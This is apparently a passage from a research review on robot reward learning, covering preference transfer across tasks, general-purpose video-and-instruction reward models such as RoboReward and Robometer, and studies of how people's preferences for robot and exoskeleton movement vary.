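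The choice of old task also made little difference. For opening a window, labels copied from pressing a button and from closing a tap were both 87% correct. For opening a drawer the figures were 76.6% and 77.0%, and for sweeping they were 69.5% and 68.4%. The gap was larger only for closing a door, at 78% and 72%. Using 16 old trajectories instead of four made almost no difference. PEARL's success may therefore depend more on how neatly the new recordings divide into good and bad than on what the old judgements contain.

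Liu and colleagues find that similar tasks transfer better. Across the ten combinations, the correlation between label accuracy and one measure of the distance between tasks was −0.67. They report that performance drops when tasks differ greatly, as simulated walking and running do. Their method also requires both tasks to have the same set of actions.

### Matching differences instead of trajectories

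*PrefO2O* addresses these weaknesses by learning what to match. One network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and a second describes each pair using the difference between its two lists. Training pushes these descriptions to predict which trajectory people preferred and to be similar across the old tasks. The method then matches new pairs to old ones using the same kind of distance as PEARL, but measured between these descriptions. A copied label counts for less if the matched old pairs have conflicting labels or the new pair looks unlike anything in the old tasks. The new task also starts with a reward model trained on the old ones.

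Graduate students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation gave the old labels, 100 comparisons per task. In simulation, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and sometimes better. When the old and new tasks involved different robots, their performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. PEARL's fell much further, even after Wang and colleagues padded its inputs with zeros to make them the same length. Wang and colleagues also tested policies trained in simulation on a real Kinova arm. Their own policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 for PEARL's, and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 1.

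All these scores count finished tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether a person's taste carries over. Wang and colleagues examined the learned descriptions and found that pairs that differed more strongly in the preferred direction also differed more in how far the arm got towards the object and how direct its path was, with a weaker link to smoothness. These are signs of general competence, which would help in almost any task. But a reward that has learned to favour direct paths would be worse for a user who wants the arm to go the long way round a laptop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about something absent from all the old tasks remain an open problem.

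*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with choices of this kind, such as whether to pass close to an obstacle or well clear of it. Its method reuses style labels on demonstrations and does not learn a reward. A network learns from old tasks to act in a named style and to recognise a demonstration's style. It then labels the style of 100 demonstrations of a new task, and the policy trains on these labelled demonstrations. In simulation, where scripts generated the demonstrations in known styles, the network recognised the style correctly 96% of the time.

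The policies followed the requested style in 84% of simulated trials, compared with 59% after ordinary training on unlabelled demonstrations. On a real arm, they did so in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary training. The labels mattered because training on the new task could erase what the policy had already learned. One policy followed requests about where to place an object 80% of the time before further training on unlabelled demonstrations, but only 52% afterwards, which is about chance level. The method works only with styles that already have a name and appear in the new task's demonstrations.

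### When the stove is hot

A new situation can call for different behaviour even when the user's priorities have not changed. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that may reach straight across a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The user values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more when it is hot. A conventional method would treat the change as a new task with a new reward.

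The method splits the reward into calibrated features and weights. A calibrated feature adjusts a measurement, such as the distance to the stove, to suit the situation. The reward is the sum of these features, weighted according to the user's priorities.

Suppose a cautious user gives the stove feature a weight of 2 and shortness of path a weight of 1. The direct path scores 1 for shortness and a detour scores 0.5. When the stove is off, the calibrated stove feature is 1 on both paths, so the totals are 3 and 2.5 and the robot takes the direct path. When the stove is hot, the feature falls to 0.1 on the direct path and 0.9 on the detour, so the totals are 1.2 and 2.3 and the robot takes the detour. A hurried user with weights of 0.5 and 2 can use the same calibrated feature. For this user, the robot takes the direct path even when the stove is hot, because the totals are 2.05 for the direct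 path and 1.45 for the detour.

To learn a calibrated feature, the program shows a person two states of the robot and its surroundings and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance to the stove. The person ignores everything else and can answer that the two are equal. If the stove is off in both states, "equal" is the right answer wherever the arm is, so such answers show when a feature doesn't matter. The program then uses ordinary comparisons to set the features' weights.

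Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in three simulated tabletop scenes in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. A program simulated the answers. The rival method learned a shared representation from up to 50 different rewards. Both methods used the same number of preliminary questions, which was 100 when the situation affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. With five or ten further comparisons to learn a new reward, calibrated features correctly predicted between 4 and 15 percentage points more of the unseen comparisons than the rival method did. The researchers report that calibrated features matched the rival's accuracy with a tenth of these further comparisons.

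The simulated person's true reward was a weighted sum of calibrated features, which is the structure the method assumes. The study also tested only how well the method predicted comparisons and did not train a policy. Tien and colleagues' results show that a reward model can predict comparisons well and still produce a poor policy. The learned features also failed to capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, which is the case that motivates the method. The researchers attribute this failure to random sampling. The heat varied continuously, so randomly chosen states would almost never have shown a completely cold stove.

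The problem did not appear in a study with 12 people, where heat took only a few fixed values. Each participant answered 100 questions about distance to the stove and 100 about distance between a utensil and a person. Each set was expected to take 8 to 10 minutes. They then rated how well each version of the feature matched their wishes, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average was 12.3 for the unadjusted feature, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so about 50 questions per feature seem to be enough. Participants judged coloured maps of the feature's values and never saw a robot act on them. They also disagreed about how the feature should be adjusted. Some wanted the arm kept away from the stove even when it was off, so one person's calibrated feature may not suit another.

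The method also needs a list of features that people can understand. Calibration adjusts the features on this list but cannot add one that the designer forgot. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) tested how complete such a list is in simulated driving. It started with four features written by hand: lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. For 14 of 15 drivers, adding one feature learned from the driver's comparisons improved predictions of that driver's other answers by 2% to 21%.

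### What has to stay the same

The methods make different assumptions about what old and new tasks share, and they also differ greatly in how much labelling they use.

| Method | What the tasks are assumed to share | Judgements used beforehand | Judgements on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | A good starting point for learning | 1.5 million, computed | 200 to 2,500 computed, or 36 to 100 from a person |
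| PEARL | The pattern of distances between trajectories | 6, computed | None |
| PrefO2O | The differences that make one trajectory better than another | 100 per task, from people | None |
| Calibrated features | The effect of the situation on each feature | 100 per feature, simulated or from people | 5 to 10, simulated |

Few-shot learning is the most able to recover if its assumption is wrong, because new comparisons can move the reward away from a bad starting point, though this may take more comparisons than starting from scratch. With calibrated features, new comparisons change only the weights, so they can't fix a feature that is wrong when the stove is cold. PEARL and PrefO2O collect no new judgements, so nothing in their training would reveal that the copied labels were backwards.

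A few new comparisons would reduce this risk. When Liu and colleagues replaced as few as five of 100 copied labels with correct ones, policies for opening a window did better than policies trained with 100 correct labels and an ordinary reward model. New comparisons can also test the copied labels. If the copied labels were no better than guesses, they would agree with at least 15 of 20 new comparisons only about 2% of the time. At four seconds each, those 20 comparisons would take a person 80 seconds.

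## Do general-purpose robot reward models work on tasks and robots they have not seen?

PEARL and PrefO2O need no new judgements, but they need recordings of the new task and further reward training. Several groups have tried to avoid both by training one large model on recordings of many tasks and robots. The model takes a typed instruction, such as "put the cup on the table", and a video of the robot's attempt, and returns a score. For a new task, the user only has to change the instruction.

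### From a video and an instruction to a score

These reward models start from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Its training, mostly on material from the internet, lets it recognise cups, drawers and grippers. The quickest way to get a reward from it is to ask it a question. In TOPReward, a method from 2026, an unmodified model is asked whether the trajectory completes the task, and the probability of the answer "true" is the reward. In an older method, GVL, the model estimates how much of the task is complete in each frame, and the frames are shuffled first so that it can't just give later ones higher scores. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that scores from unmodified models are not calibrated measures of progress and often need adjusting before a robot can train on them.

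The alternative is to train the model further on robot videos with progress labels, which are scores for how far an attempt has got towards finishing its task. The model needs the instruction as well as the video, because a cup in an open drawer could show the end of "put the cup in the drawer" or the start of "take the cup out of the drawer".

### Making failures out of successes

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model made by Alibaba. The smaller has 4 billion adjustable numbers and the larger 8 billion. Each takes a video of a whole attempt and returns a score from 1 to 5:

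- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

Lee and colleagues score progress on a five-level scale, based only on the final state. They chose the scale after a test on three simulated tasks, with labels computed by the simulator. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, whether the score had five levels or was continuous. Policies trained on a learned reward for success or failure alone did much worse. Lee and colleagues preferred five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

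The researchers' main source of video was Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Almost all of it shows robots succeeding, so a model trained on it alone could do well by giving every video a 5. They created examples of failure by keeping the videos and changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and none if the instruction was to clean the pot.

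Other AI models did this relabelling. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that the robot would have fallen short of by different amounts. A Qwen text model then wrote one instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checked each set and rejected those that didn't fit the scale. The researchers also cut successful videos short so that the robot appeared to stop partway.

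Both tricks reduced the model's error. On the test described below, the smaller model was wrong by 0.845 points on average, compared with 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without any artificial failures. Even the model without artificial failures was trained on real ones, because 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies and score how well each attempt carried out its instruction. But RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and what the model learned from those failures did not carry over to other robots.

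### New instructions on familiar robots

The test, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 23 sources. Its measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted score − correct score|,

where N is the number of examples. Lee and colleagues compute it separately for each source and then average over the sources. They compared 22 models, including their own two. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691 and the full GPT-5 with 0.811. The unmodified Qwen3-VL of the same size had an error of 0.892. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906.

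The lead over GPT-5 mini is small and depends on how the results are averaged. Each source counts equally, so 19 videos of a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as 1,000 from RoboArena. GPT-5 mini had the lower error on 12 of the 23 sources.

GPT-5 mini also helped to make the labels, which may have favoured it. One human annotator checked each test example, but saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, and could only accept or reject the example. This is easier than scoring a video from scratch, and may let through mistakes that the labels and GPT-5 mini share. The RoboArena part is a fairer comparison because people gave the original scores. There the larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.768, GPT-5 mini 0.862 and GPT-5 1.028. GPT-5 mini still did better than GPT-5, so its part in the labelling can't explain its whole advantage. The ranking covers models released up to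 December 2025. Much stronger general models have appeared since, and their order could be different.

To keep the test tasks separate from the training tasks, Lee and colleagues divided the examples so that no original instruction appeared in both sets. However, every source of test videos also supplied training videos. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can score new instructions on robots it saw in training, usually in laboratories it also saw.

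Even under these conditions, results varied so widely that the average error is a poor guide to whether the model will work on a particular robot. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.100 on pick-and-place videos from San Diego, but 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel in Tokyo. On household tasks from the Austin VIOLA source, its error was 1.200, while Gemini 3 Flash had 0.100. The Tokyo and Austin sources had supplied only 161 and 167 training examples, but scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because two other sources with 97 and 168 examples had errors below 0.5.

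### Does a lower error mean better training?

Two reward models can have the same average error but make very different mistakes. Suppose each scores six attempts. The first is one point off on four of them and exactly right on the other two, so its average error is 4/6, or 0.67. The second is exactly right on five but gives a 5 to a complete failure that should score 1, so its average error is also 4/6. The second is probably the more dangerous reward model, since a policy trained on it can learn to repeat that failure.

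Lee and colleagues tested whether reward models with lower error train better policies. On the three simulated tasks, they took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each one's error on unseen recordings, and used each as the reward for reinforcement learning. The correlation between a version's accuracy and its trained policy's success was 0.83. The versions ranged from an unmodified model to a fully trained one, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, so the result doesn't show that error can be used to pick the better of two good models. The wide range may also explain why the result seems to conflict with that of Tien and colleagues, whose small reward models predicted unseen comparisons well and still trained bad policies.

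The reinforcement learning method may also have helped. Lee and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations and adjusted only the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. A robot trained this way stays fairly close to what it can already do, so it is less likely to discover strange behaviour that the reward model overrates.

The researchers then trained a real WidowX arm to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and to open a drawer, two tasks that were new to the reward models. In one condition a person judged every attempt, and in the others a reward model did.

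| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between RoboReward and the person is five successes on the first task and two on the second. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is clearer, at least on the monkey task. These are good results for a reward that needed no labels from the new tasks. However, the robot was not new to the model, because 3,826 of the training examples show a WidowX.

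Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to spot. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video in which the drawer stayed closed, it named the objects correctly but described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. It seems to have filled in what usually happens in such a task.

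### Learning from failures by comparing them

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) handles the shortage of failures differently, by learning progress from successful videos and learning from failures through comparisons. A successful demonstration is easy to label if one assumes steady progress. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the label t/T, so the middle of the recording counts as half done. A failed attempt has no such obvious label, because the robot may almost reach the goal, drop the object and start again. However, it is usually clear that the failure is worse than a success at the same task, so the two can still be compared.

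A program assembled three kinds of comparison. The first pairs videos of two attempts at the same task, one better than the other. The second pairs videos of different tasks with an instruction that fits only one of them. The third pairs a successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. This rewinding technique comes from earlier work, including *ReWiND* (2025) by Jiahui Zhang, Yusen Luo and colleagues, who used it to imitate failures when training a much smaller progress model.

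The training set contains just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. According to the appendix to *Robometer*, many recordings continue after the task is finished, which makes t/T misleading. The researchers spent about two minutes per source watching ten videos to estimate when the task was usually done. If a source's endings varied too much, they used its recordings only for comparisons.

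Robometer is also built on Qwen3-VL, using the 4-billion-parameter version. It takes eight frames from a video, and after each one, a small added network outputs a progress score based on the instruction and the frames so far. During training, the model also receives a second video and predicts which of the two better follows the instruction. Only the progress score is used as the reward, but training on comparisons improves it indirectly because both predictions depend on the same underlying network.

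The Bradley-Terry model scores each video separately, whereas Robometer can process both videos together before choosing between them. When the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model instead, the progress scores put attempts in the right order much less reliably.

### Measuring order instead of progress

The researchers tested this ordering with Kendall's τa. They compared the order of the model's final scores for failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task with the correct order. τa is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is similar to Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, except that tied scores also count against the model.

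Suppose a model gives the failure 0.2, the mediocre attempt 0.9 and the success 0.7. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τa is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A model that ranks all three correctly gets 1, and a model that gives them all the same score gets 0.

A more common test than τa, the value-order correlation, measures how steadily predicted progress rises over time in a successful video. A model that only tracked how much of the video had played would get a perfect score on it, but would score 0 on τa because it would give every finished recording the same final value, whether or not the robot succeeded. Liang and colleagues' results on new scenes show how much this weakness in the value-order correlation matters.

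| Training | τa | Correlation with time | Average lead of successes over failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, while τa doubled. Without ties, a τa of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The model trained on progress alone gave higher scores towards the end of a video, but its final scores for failures were almost as high as those for successes. Comparisons helped even without real failures, because the program could still use rewound videos and mismatched instructions. In a separate test, leaving out rewinding lowered τa from 0.64 to 0.48, more than leaving out either of the other two kinds of comparison.

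A large dataset was not enough without a pretrained vision-language model. Liang and colleagues also trained ReWiND's network on their million trajectories, and its τa was 0.01. Enlarging the network and adding comparisons didn't help. ReWiND was designed for small datasets, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works on them.

### Robots absent from the training data

The new scenes came from three institutions, and the test videos include three kinds of robot arm (Koch, Trossen and SO-101) that were not in Robometer's training data, so they test transfer between robots better than RoboRewardBench does. In the appendix to *Robometer*, τa is 0.48 for the Koch arms, 0.57 for the Trossen and 0.87 for the SO-101. The average is 0.64, compared with 0.65 for the three sets of videos with kinds of arm that were in the training data.

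Robometer did about as well on unfamiliar arms as on familiar ones. The evidence is limited, because the Trossen and SO-101 sets have only 27 and 30 videos, and the tasks differ from set to set. All the arms also do fairly ordinary household tasks at a table, so the result is little evidence of how Robometer would do on a robot that moves or handles things differently.

On the same videos of new scenes, the smaller RoboReward model ordered attempts slightly better than the larger one (τa of 0.50 versus 0.47), although the larger model had a much lower error on RoboRewardBench. Liang and colleagues suspect that larger models do well on that benchmark because its scores take five discrete values and are based only on the final frame.

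More varied data probably explains part of Robometer's lead, but not all of it. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's dataset, which is one-twentieth the size, τa was still 0.55. The larger dataset improved the average but not the results on two new robots, the Koch and Trossen arms, where the version trained on less data did better, with 0.53 and 0.65.

### From better scores to better policies

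Liang and colleagues first tested whether the reward could train a policy from scratch, much as McKinney and colleagues' relearning test requires. They trained a version of Robometer on one part of a simulated benchmark and froze it. New policies then learned two other tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs for each reward. Policies trained with Robometer needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as those rewarded only for success. Versions of Robometer with a lower τa also trained policies more slowly. The results are encouraging because the reward had to guide untrained policies through tasks it had never seen. But the training and test tasks shared a simulator and a robot, and the researchers chose tasks that a policy can learn without a progress score.

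In the main test on a real robot, a Franka arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. It started with π0, a general-purpose policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps of practice (about 40 minutes), it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) with Robometer and 11 of 20 (55%) with the smaller RoboReward model.

In this experiment, the robot lost one point at each step, and the reward model's progress score offset part of that loss. The model also determined when the robot had succeeded, which ended the attempt and stopped the losses, so a false success benefited the policy. During practice, RoboReward declared success 51 times, and 45 of these were false. It often gave the maximum score when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer declared success 18 times and was right every time.

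The same problem appeared in a longer task, in which the arm had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model's output determined when the arm moved on to the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often counted corn lying near the pot as a success. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RoboReward, because it was designed to score finished attempts and the larger version might have made fewer mistakes.

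Robometer also worked as a reward on the unfamiliar SO-101 arm. The policy learned from recordings of successes and failures that Robometer scored, without practising on the robot. On two tasks, putting bread in an oven and putting a bowl on a plate, the policy succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as one trained with the better of two other rewards. This is the most direct evidence that a general reward model can help train a robot it has never seen, although it covers only two tasks.

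Despite its 18 correct verdicts, Robometer can still mistake failures for successes. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with drawers, training on its scores made a real arm open the wrong drawer more often. A bowl may be easier to distinguish from other objects than one drawer is from another in the same cabinet. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss rare or subtle failures unlike those in its training data.

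### When time stands in for progress

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, relied even more heavily on the timing of demonstrations. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They used these labels to train three separate versions of Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress, one detects whether the task is complete, and one predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal. The videos came from 24 sources, including real robots, people and simulators.

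The progress model did not predict these labels very accurately. Its average error on unseen frames was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the unmodified Qwen3-VL. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of only 0.273. The labels may be part of the problem, because one person may spend half of a demonstration lining up the gripper while another does it immediately, so the same picture can have very different labels. The model did much better at recognising success in a simulator it had not trained on. It scored a successful example above an unsuccessful one about 87% of the time, with success determined by the simulator's own signals.

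In that simulator, Wu and colleagues tried to improve a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time, using several reward models. Success rose to 58.9% with their progress model, 57.4% with Robometer and 60.7% with the simulator's own reward, but fell to 53.4% with the larger RoboReward model. Each result comes from a single training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by one to three percentage points, so the experiment can't rank the reward models reliably. It does show that a reward model can do well on a benchmark and still bring no improvement in a new setting.

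The improvements were larger on real robots. The researchers recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the progress model, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Over 60 trials per task, success rose from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 43% to 55% for stacking a can on a cube, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer, and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of its box. With scores from the unmodified Qwen3-VL, success reached 95% on the tissue task but fell to 18% on the drawer task. The extra training made the scores more reliable across tasks, though not better on every one. Because the policy only imitated recorded attempts, it could not exploit errors in the reward by trying new behaviour.

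### Finished, but finished how?

Most of what these models learn comes from assumptions about progress, not from people's judgements of robot behaviour. Human scores cover about 16% of RoboReward's training examples, and RoboArena's evaluators scored between 1% and 2% of the trajectories in Robometer's collection. These people were asked how well the robot had carried out the instruction, so little can be learned from their answers about which way of doing it they would have preferred.

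A robot might put a cup on a table gently in ten seconds, or swing it over someone's laptop and bang it down in four. If recordings of both count as successes, the labels t/T run from near 0 to 1 in each, and both final frames get the highest score. RoboReward's scale doesn't distinguish them either, because it is based only on the final state and sets no time limit. From rewound videos, a model learns that taking the cup away again is bad, and from mismatched instructions it learns that moving a plate is the wrong task, but it doesn't learn from either to prefer the gentle demonstration.

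The models may also be unable to detect the difference. Eight frames from a ten-second video are more than a second apart, so the bang could easily fall between two of them. Liang and colleagues note that their model has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grip is, so it can't detect a problem with either until it becomes visible.

Reward models transfer more easily when they judge only narrow questions that people largely agree on, such as whether a drawer is open. A model can learn to judge this from one group's recordings and apply it to another group's robot. People may disagree about how fast the arm should move or how much room it should leave around them, so fitting a reward to a particular user remains a separate problem.

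A user can put some of these wishes into the instruction. For example, one task in Robometer's test videos is to move a computer mouse while avoiding another object. More detailed instructions can also improve the scores. In one example in the appendix to *Robometer*, predicted progress stalled when the instruction was simply to make coffee, but rose steadily when it spelled out the steps. Putting a wish into the instruction only works if people can express it in words and the model has learned to recognise it. One of Robometer's sources focuses on how a robot moves, with instructions such as stirring three times, but it supplies only 83 of the million trajectories.

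## How much do people's preferences for robot behaviour differ?

Two people who watch the same pair of clips can give different answers because they want different things, because they noticed different details, or because one of them made a mistake. Only the first reason calls for different rewards, so disagreement rates mean little without data on how consistently each person answers.

### The same person, asked twice

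Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, measured how often people repeat their own answers. They asked 42 people to compare videos of a simulated robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. Each person judged 105 pairs and saw ten of these a second time. The half who saw only the two videos side by side gave the same answer on 79% of the repeats. The other half used an interface that also pointed out unusual features of each trajectory, replayed key moments and suggested a break to people who became inconsistent. They gave the same answer on 89%.

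These figures give a rough standard for judging disagreement between people. Suppose each person has a settled answer to a question but gives the other one by mistake with probability e. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

(1 − e)² + e²,

which equals 0.79 when e is about 0.12. The chance that two people with identical tastes agree is given by the same formula, so they too would agree only 79% of the time. Agreement well below that suggests that tastes differ. The standard is probably somewhat generous, because all the repeats came within one session and people may have remembered some of their answers.

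Some disagreement also comes from what people overlook. Lyu and colleagues asked the 21 users of the plain interface which of 11 features they had noticed. All had noticed collisions, but seven had paid no attention to speed and eight had ignored the orientation of the can. People's criteria can also change as they watch the robot. In an earlier round of interviews, one person first thought that the robot must never knock a can over, but gave collisions a lower priority after seeing it pick up a fallen can.

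The second interface may therefore have made people more consistent partly by drawing their attention to the same features each time. More consistent answers aren't necessarily closer to what someone would want from a robot at home. People were also poor judges of their own reliability, since the two groups were about equally confident. At least five people judged every pair in the plain-interface group, but Lyu and colleagues do not report how often those people agreed.

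### Household tasks with a robot arm

*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied the preferences of people who worked directly with a robot arm. A user first demonstrated a household task, such as putting dishware into a dishwasher. The program then generated versions of the movement that balanced several objectives differently. Each version was on the Pareto front, meaning it could not improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Over several interactions, the program estimated which trade-off the user preferred. The user then demonstrated a second task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse the preference from the first.

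The team first ran a study with ten people to check the choice of objectives and options, then ran the main study with 20. According to ELSP, the journal's publisher, users differed from one another in what they wanted on each task, and preferences also varied between tasks. Users wanted the robot to place a dish differently from how it closed the dishwasher, and the smoothness they wanted differed significantly between tasks.

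A reward fitted to one user on one task may be wrong for the same user on the next, even if the user's priorities haven't changed. For example, someone who worries about breakages might want a plate set down very smoothly but not care how a door closes.

Hertel and colleagues also found that users generally shared a preference for smooth movement, smoother than in their own demonstrations. The study used only short tasks and one type of robot, an arm. Twenty people are enough to show that preferences vary, but too few to show how common each preference is in the wider population.

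### An online study with 930 people

*The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements* (Hostettler, 2024) tested whether people's backgrounds predict their preferences. Ten earlier studies had given conflicting answers, partly because they used robots as different as a robotic dog and an industrial arm. Hostettler showed 930 people five videos online, each with two versions of a movement by an industrial arm, and asked which version they preferred. Hostettler then related their choices to their gender, age, location, education, affinity for technology and experience with robots.

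| Movement | More popular version | Significant differences between groups | Variation explained by all six characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | From the side | People in Africa chose a straight approach more often than people in Europe, as did people aged 30 or under compared with older people | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| Range | Large | People with experience of robots chose the large range more often | 1.1% to 1.5% |
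| Rotation | Conventional | None | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Smoothness | Smooth | Men chose "nervous" movement more often than women, as did people in Africa compared with people in Europe or North America | 3.4% to 5.2% |
| Speed | Almost evenly split | Men and people aged 30 or under chose fast movement more often | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The ranges in the last column come from two ways of calculating the same quantity. For the first four movements, every group had the same favourite as the whole sample. For speed, the favourite differed by gender and age. Men chose fast movement more often than women (57% against 43%), and people aged 30 or under chose it more often than older people (54% against 44%).

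Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The analysis made 35 comparisons between groups, so one or two would probably look significant even if background made no difference. The differences in approach and range are the most doubtful, because the six characteristics together did not significantly predict choices for those two movements. The effects of gender on speed and of location on smoothness are much stronger. The sample also limits the conclusions about culture, because Hostettler left out the few participants from Asia, South America and Australia.

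Even gender, which clearly affects the speed people prefer, is of little use for predicting what one person wants. The group percentages imply that 461 of the 930 people preferred the fast version. Two people picked at random would agree about speed 50% of the time, and two women would agree 51% of the time.

People also disagreed considerably about the other movements. Hostettler's statistical models correctly predicted 78% of choices for smoothness and between 59% and 64% for approach, range and rotation. Always guessing the popular version would probably have done no better, so the majorities were probably no larger than these percentages. If everyone had shared one preference and made mistakes 12% of the time, as people did with Lyu and colleagues' plain interface, the majority would have been 88%. With a majority of 78%, two people agree about 66% of the time, well below the 79% expected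 if they shared a preference.

The comparison is rough, because the videos were different and paid online participants may answer more carelessly. A small majority can also mean that many people had no preference and picked a version at random, since they couldn't choose a tie. Answers about speed varied with gender and age, so the even split can't be entirely random. But a reward model fitted to all 930 answers would treat the two speeds as equally good, whether people were split between two strong preferences or mostly didn't care.

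### A shared favourite can hide wide variation

Hostettler found that most preferences differed little between demographic groups, while Hertel and colleagues concluded that robots should adapt to each user. Both can be right, partly because Hostettler compared groups, and men and women can have the same average preference while the people within each group differ widely. If six characteristics explain at most about 5% of the variation in people's choices, the rest comes from personal taste, mistakes and anything else the survey didn't ask about.

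How much people appear to differ also depends on how they are asked. Suppose five people would ideally set a robot's smoothness to 5.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they have to choose between a setting of 2 and a setting of 8, all five choose 8, because it is closer to what each of them wants. If they use a slider instead, their answers would differ by up to 4 points. A robot fixed at 8 would still be 2.5 points too smooth for the person who wants 5.5.

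Of the 18 people who worked with a real Franka arm in *Text2Interaction* (2024), 94% preferred the arm when it followed a predefined set of preferences about how to move over when it aimed only to complete the task. They agreed less about its settings. Half chose an intermediate controller setting and half chose the expert one, which the study interprets as a general preference for a faster robot. A third had a strong preference about which safety mode the robot used, while the majority may not have minded.

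A robot trained with a single reward for all users can suit people better than one that ignores their preferences, but still not behave quite as many of them want. How much those users lose depends on how strongly they feel about the difference, which a simple choice between two videos doesn't measure.

### When people can feel the difference

People who wear a robot have more information for judging it than people who watch a video. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) used comparisons to find each wearer's favourite way of walking in Atalante, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the method to six adjustable features of the gait and tested it with six able-bodied people. Comfort in Atalante is hard to measure without such comparisons.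 The device walks without effort from the wearer, so the energy a person uses is a poor guide to how good the gait is.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 people adjust a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill. Participants used a thumbstick to change four timings that determined when the motors pushed the thigh forwards or backwards. They took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, or a little over a fifth of a second. One timing varied much less than the other three, and the researchers suggest that a narrow range or even a fixed value for it might suit everyone.

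Some of this variation may come from the way people searched. For each timing, a typical participant tried only about half of the range that the group explored, so two people could end up with different settings without trying each other's. Small changes may also have mattered little, since moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy people used, although they may still have felt the change.

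Wearers can also disagree about a difference they all notice. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* (2017), everyone who tried two controllers for a hip exoskeleton found them dramatically different, but some preferred one and some the other. One controller responded to electrical activity in the wearer's muscles. Most people felt it was better timed and gave more help, but its help could vary from step to step, which bothered some more than others. People did not always prefer the controller with which they used less energy.

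Repeated trials are better evidence that such preferences are stable. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people adjusted the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton and, without seeing the settings, reliably returned to the ones they preferred.

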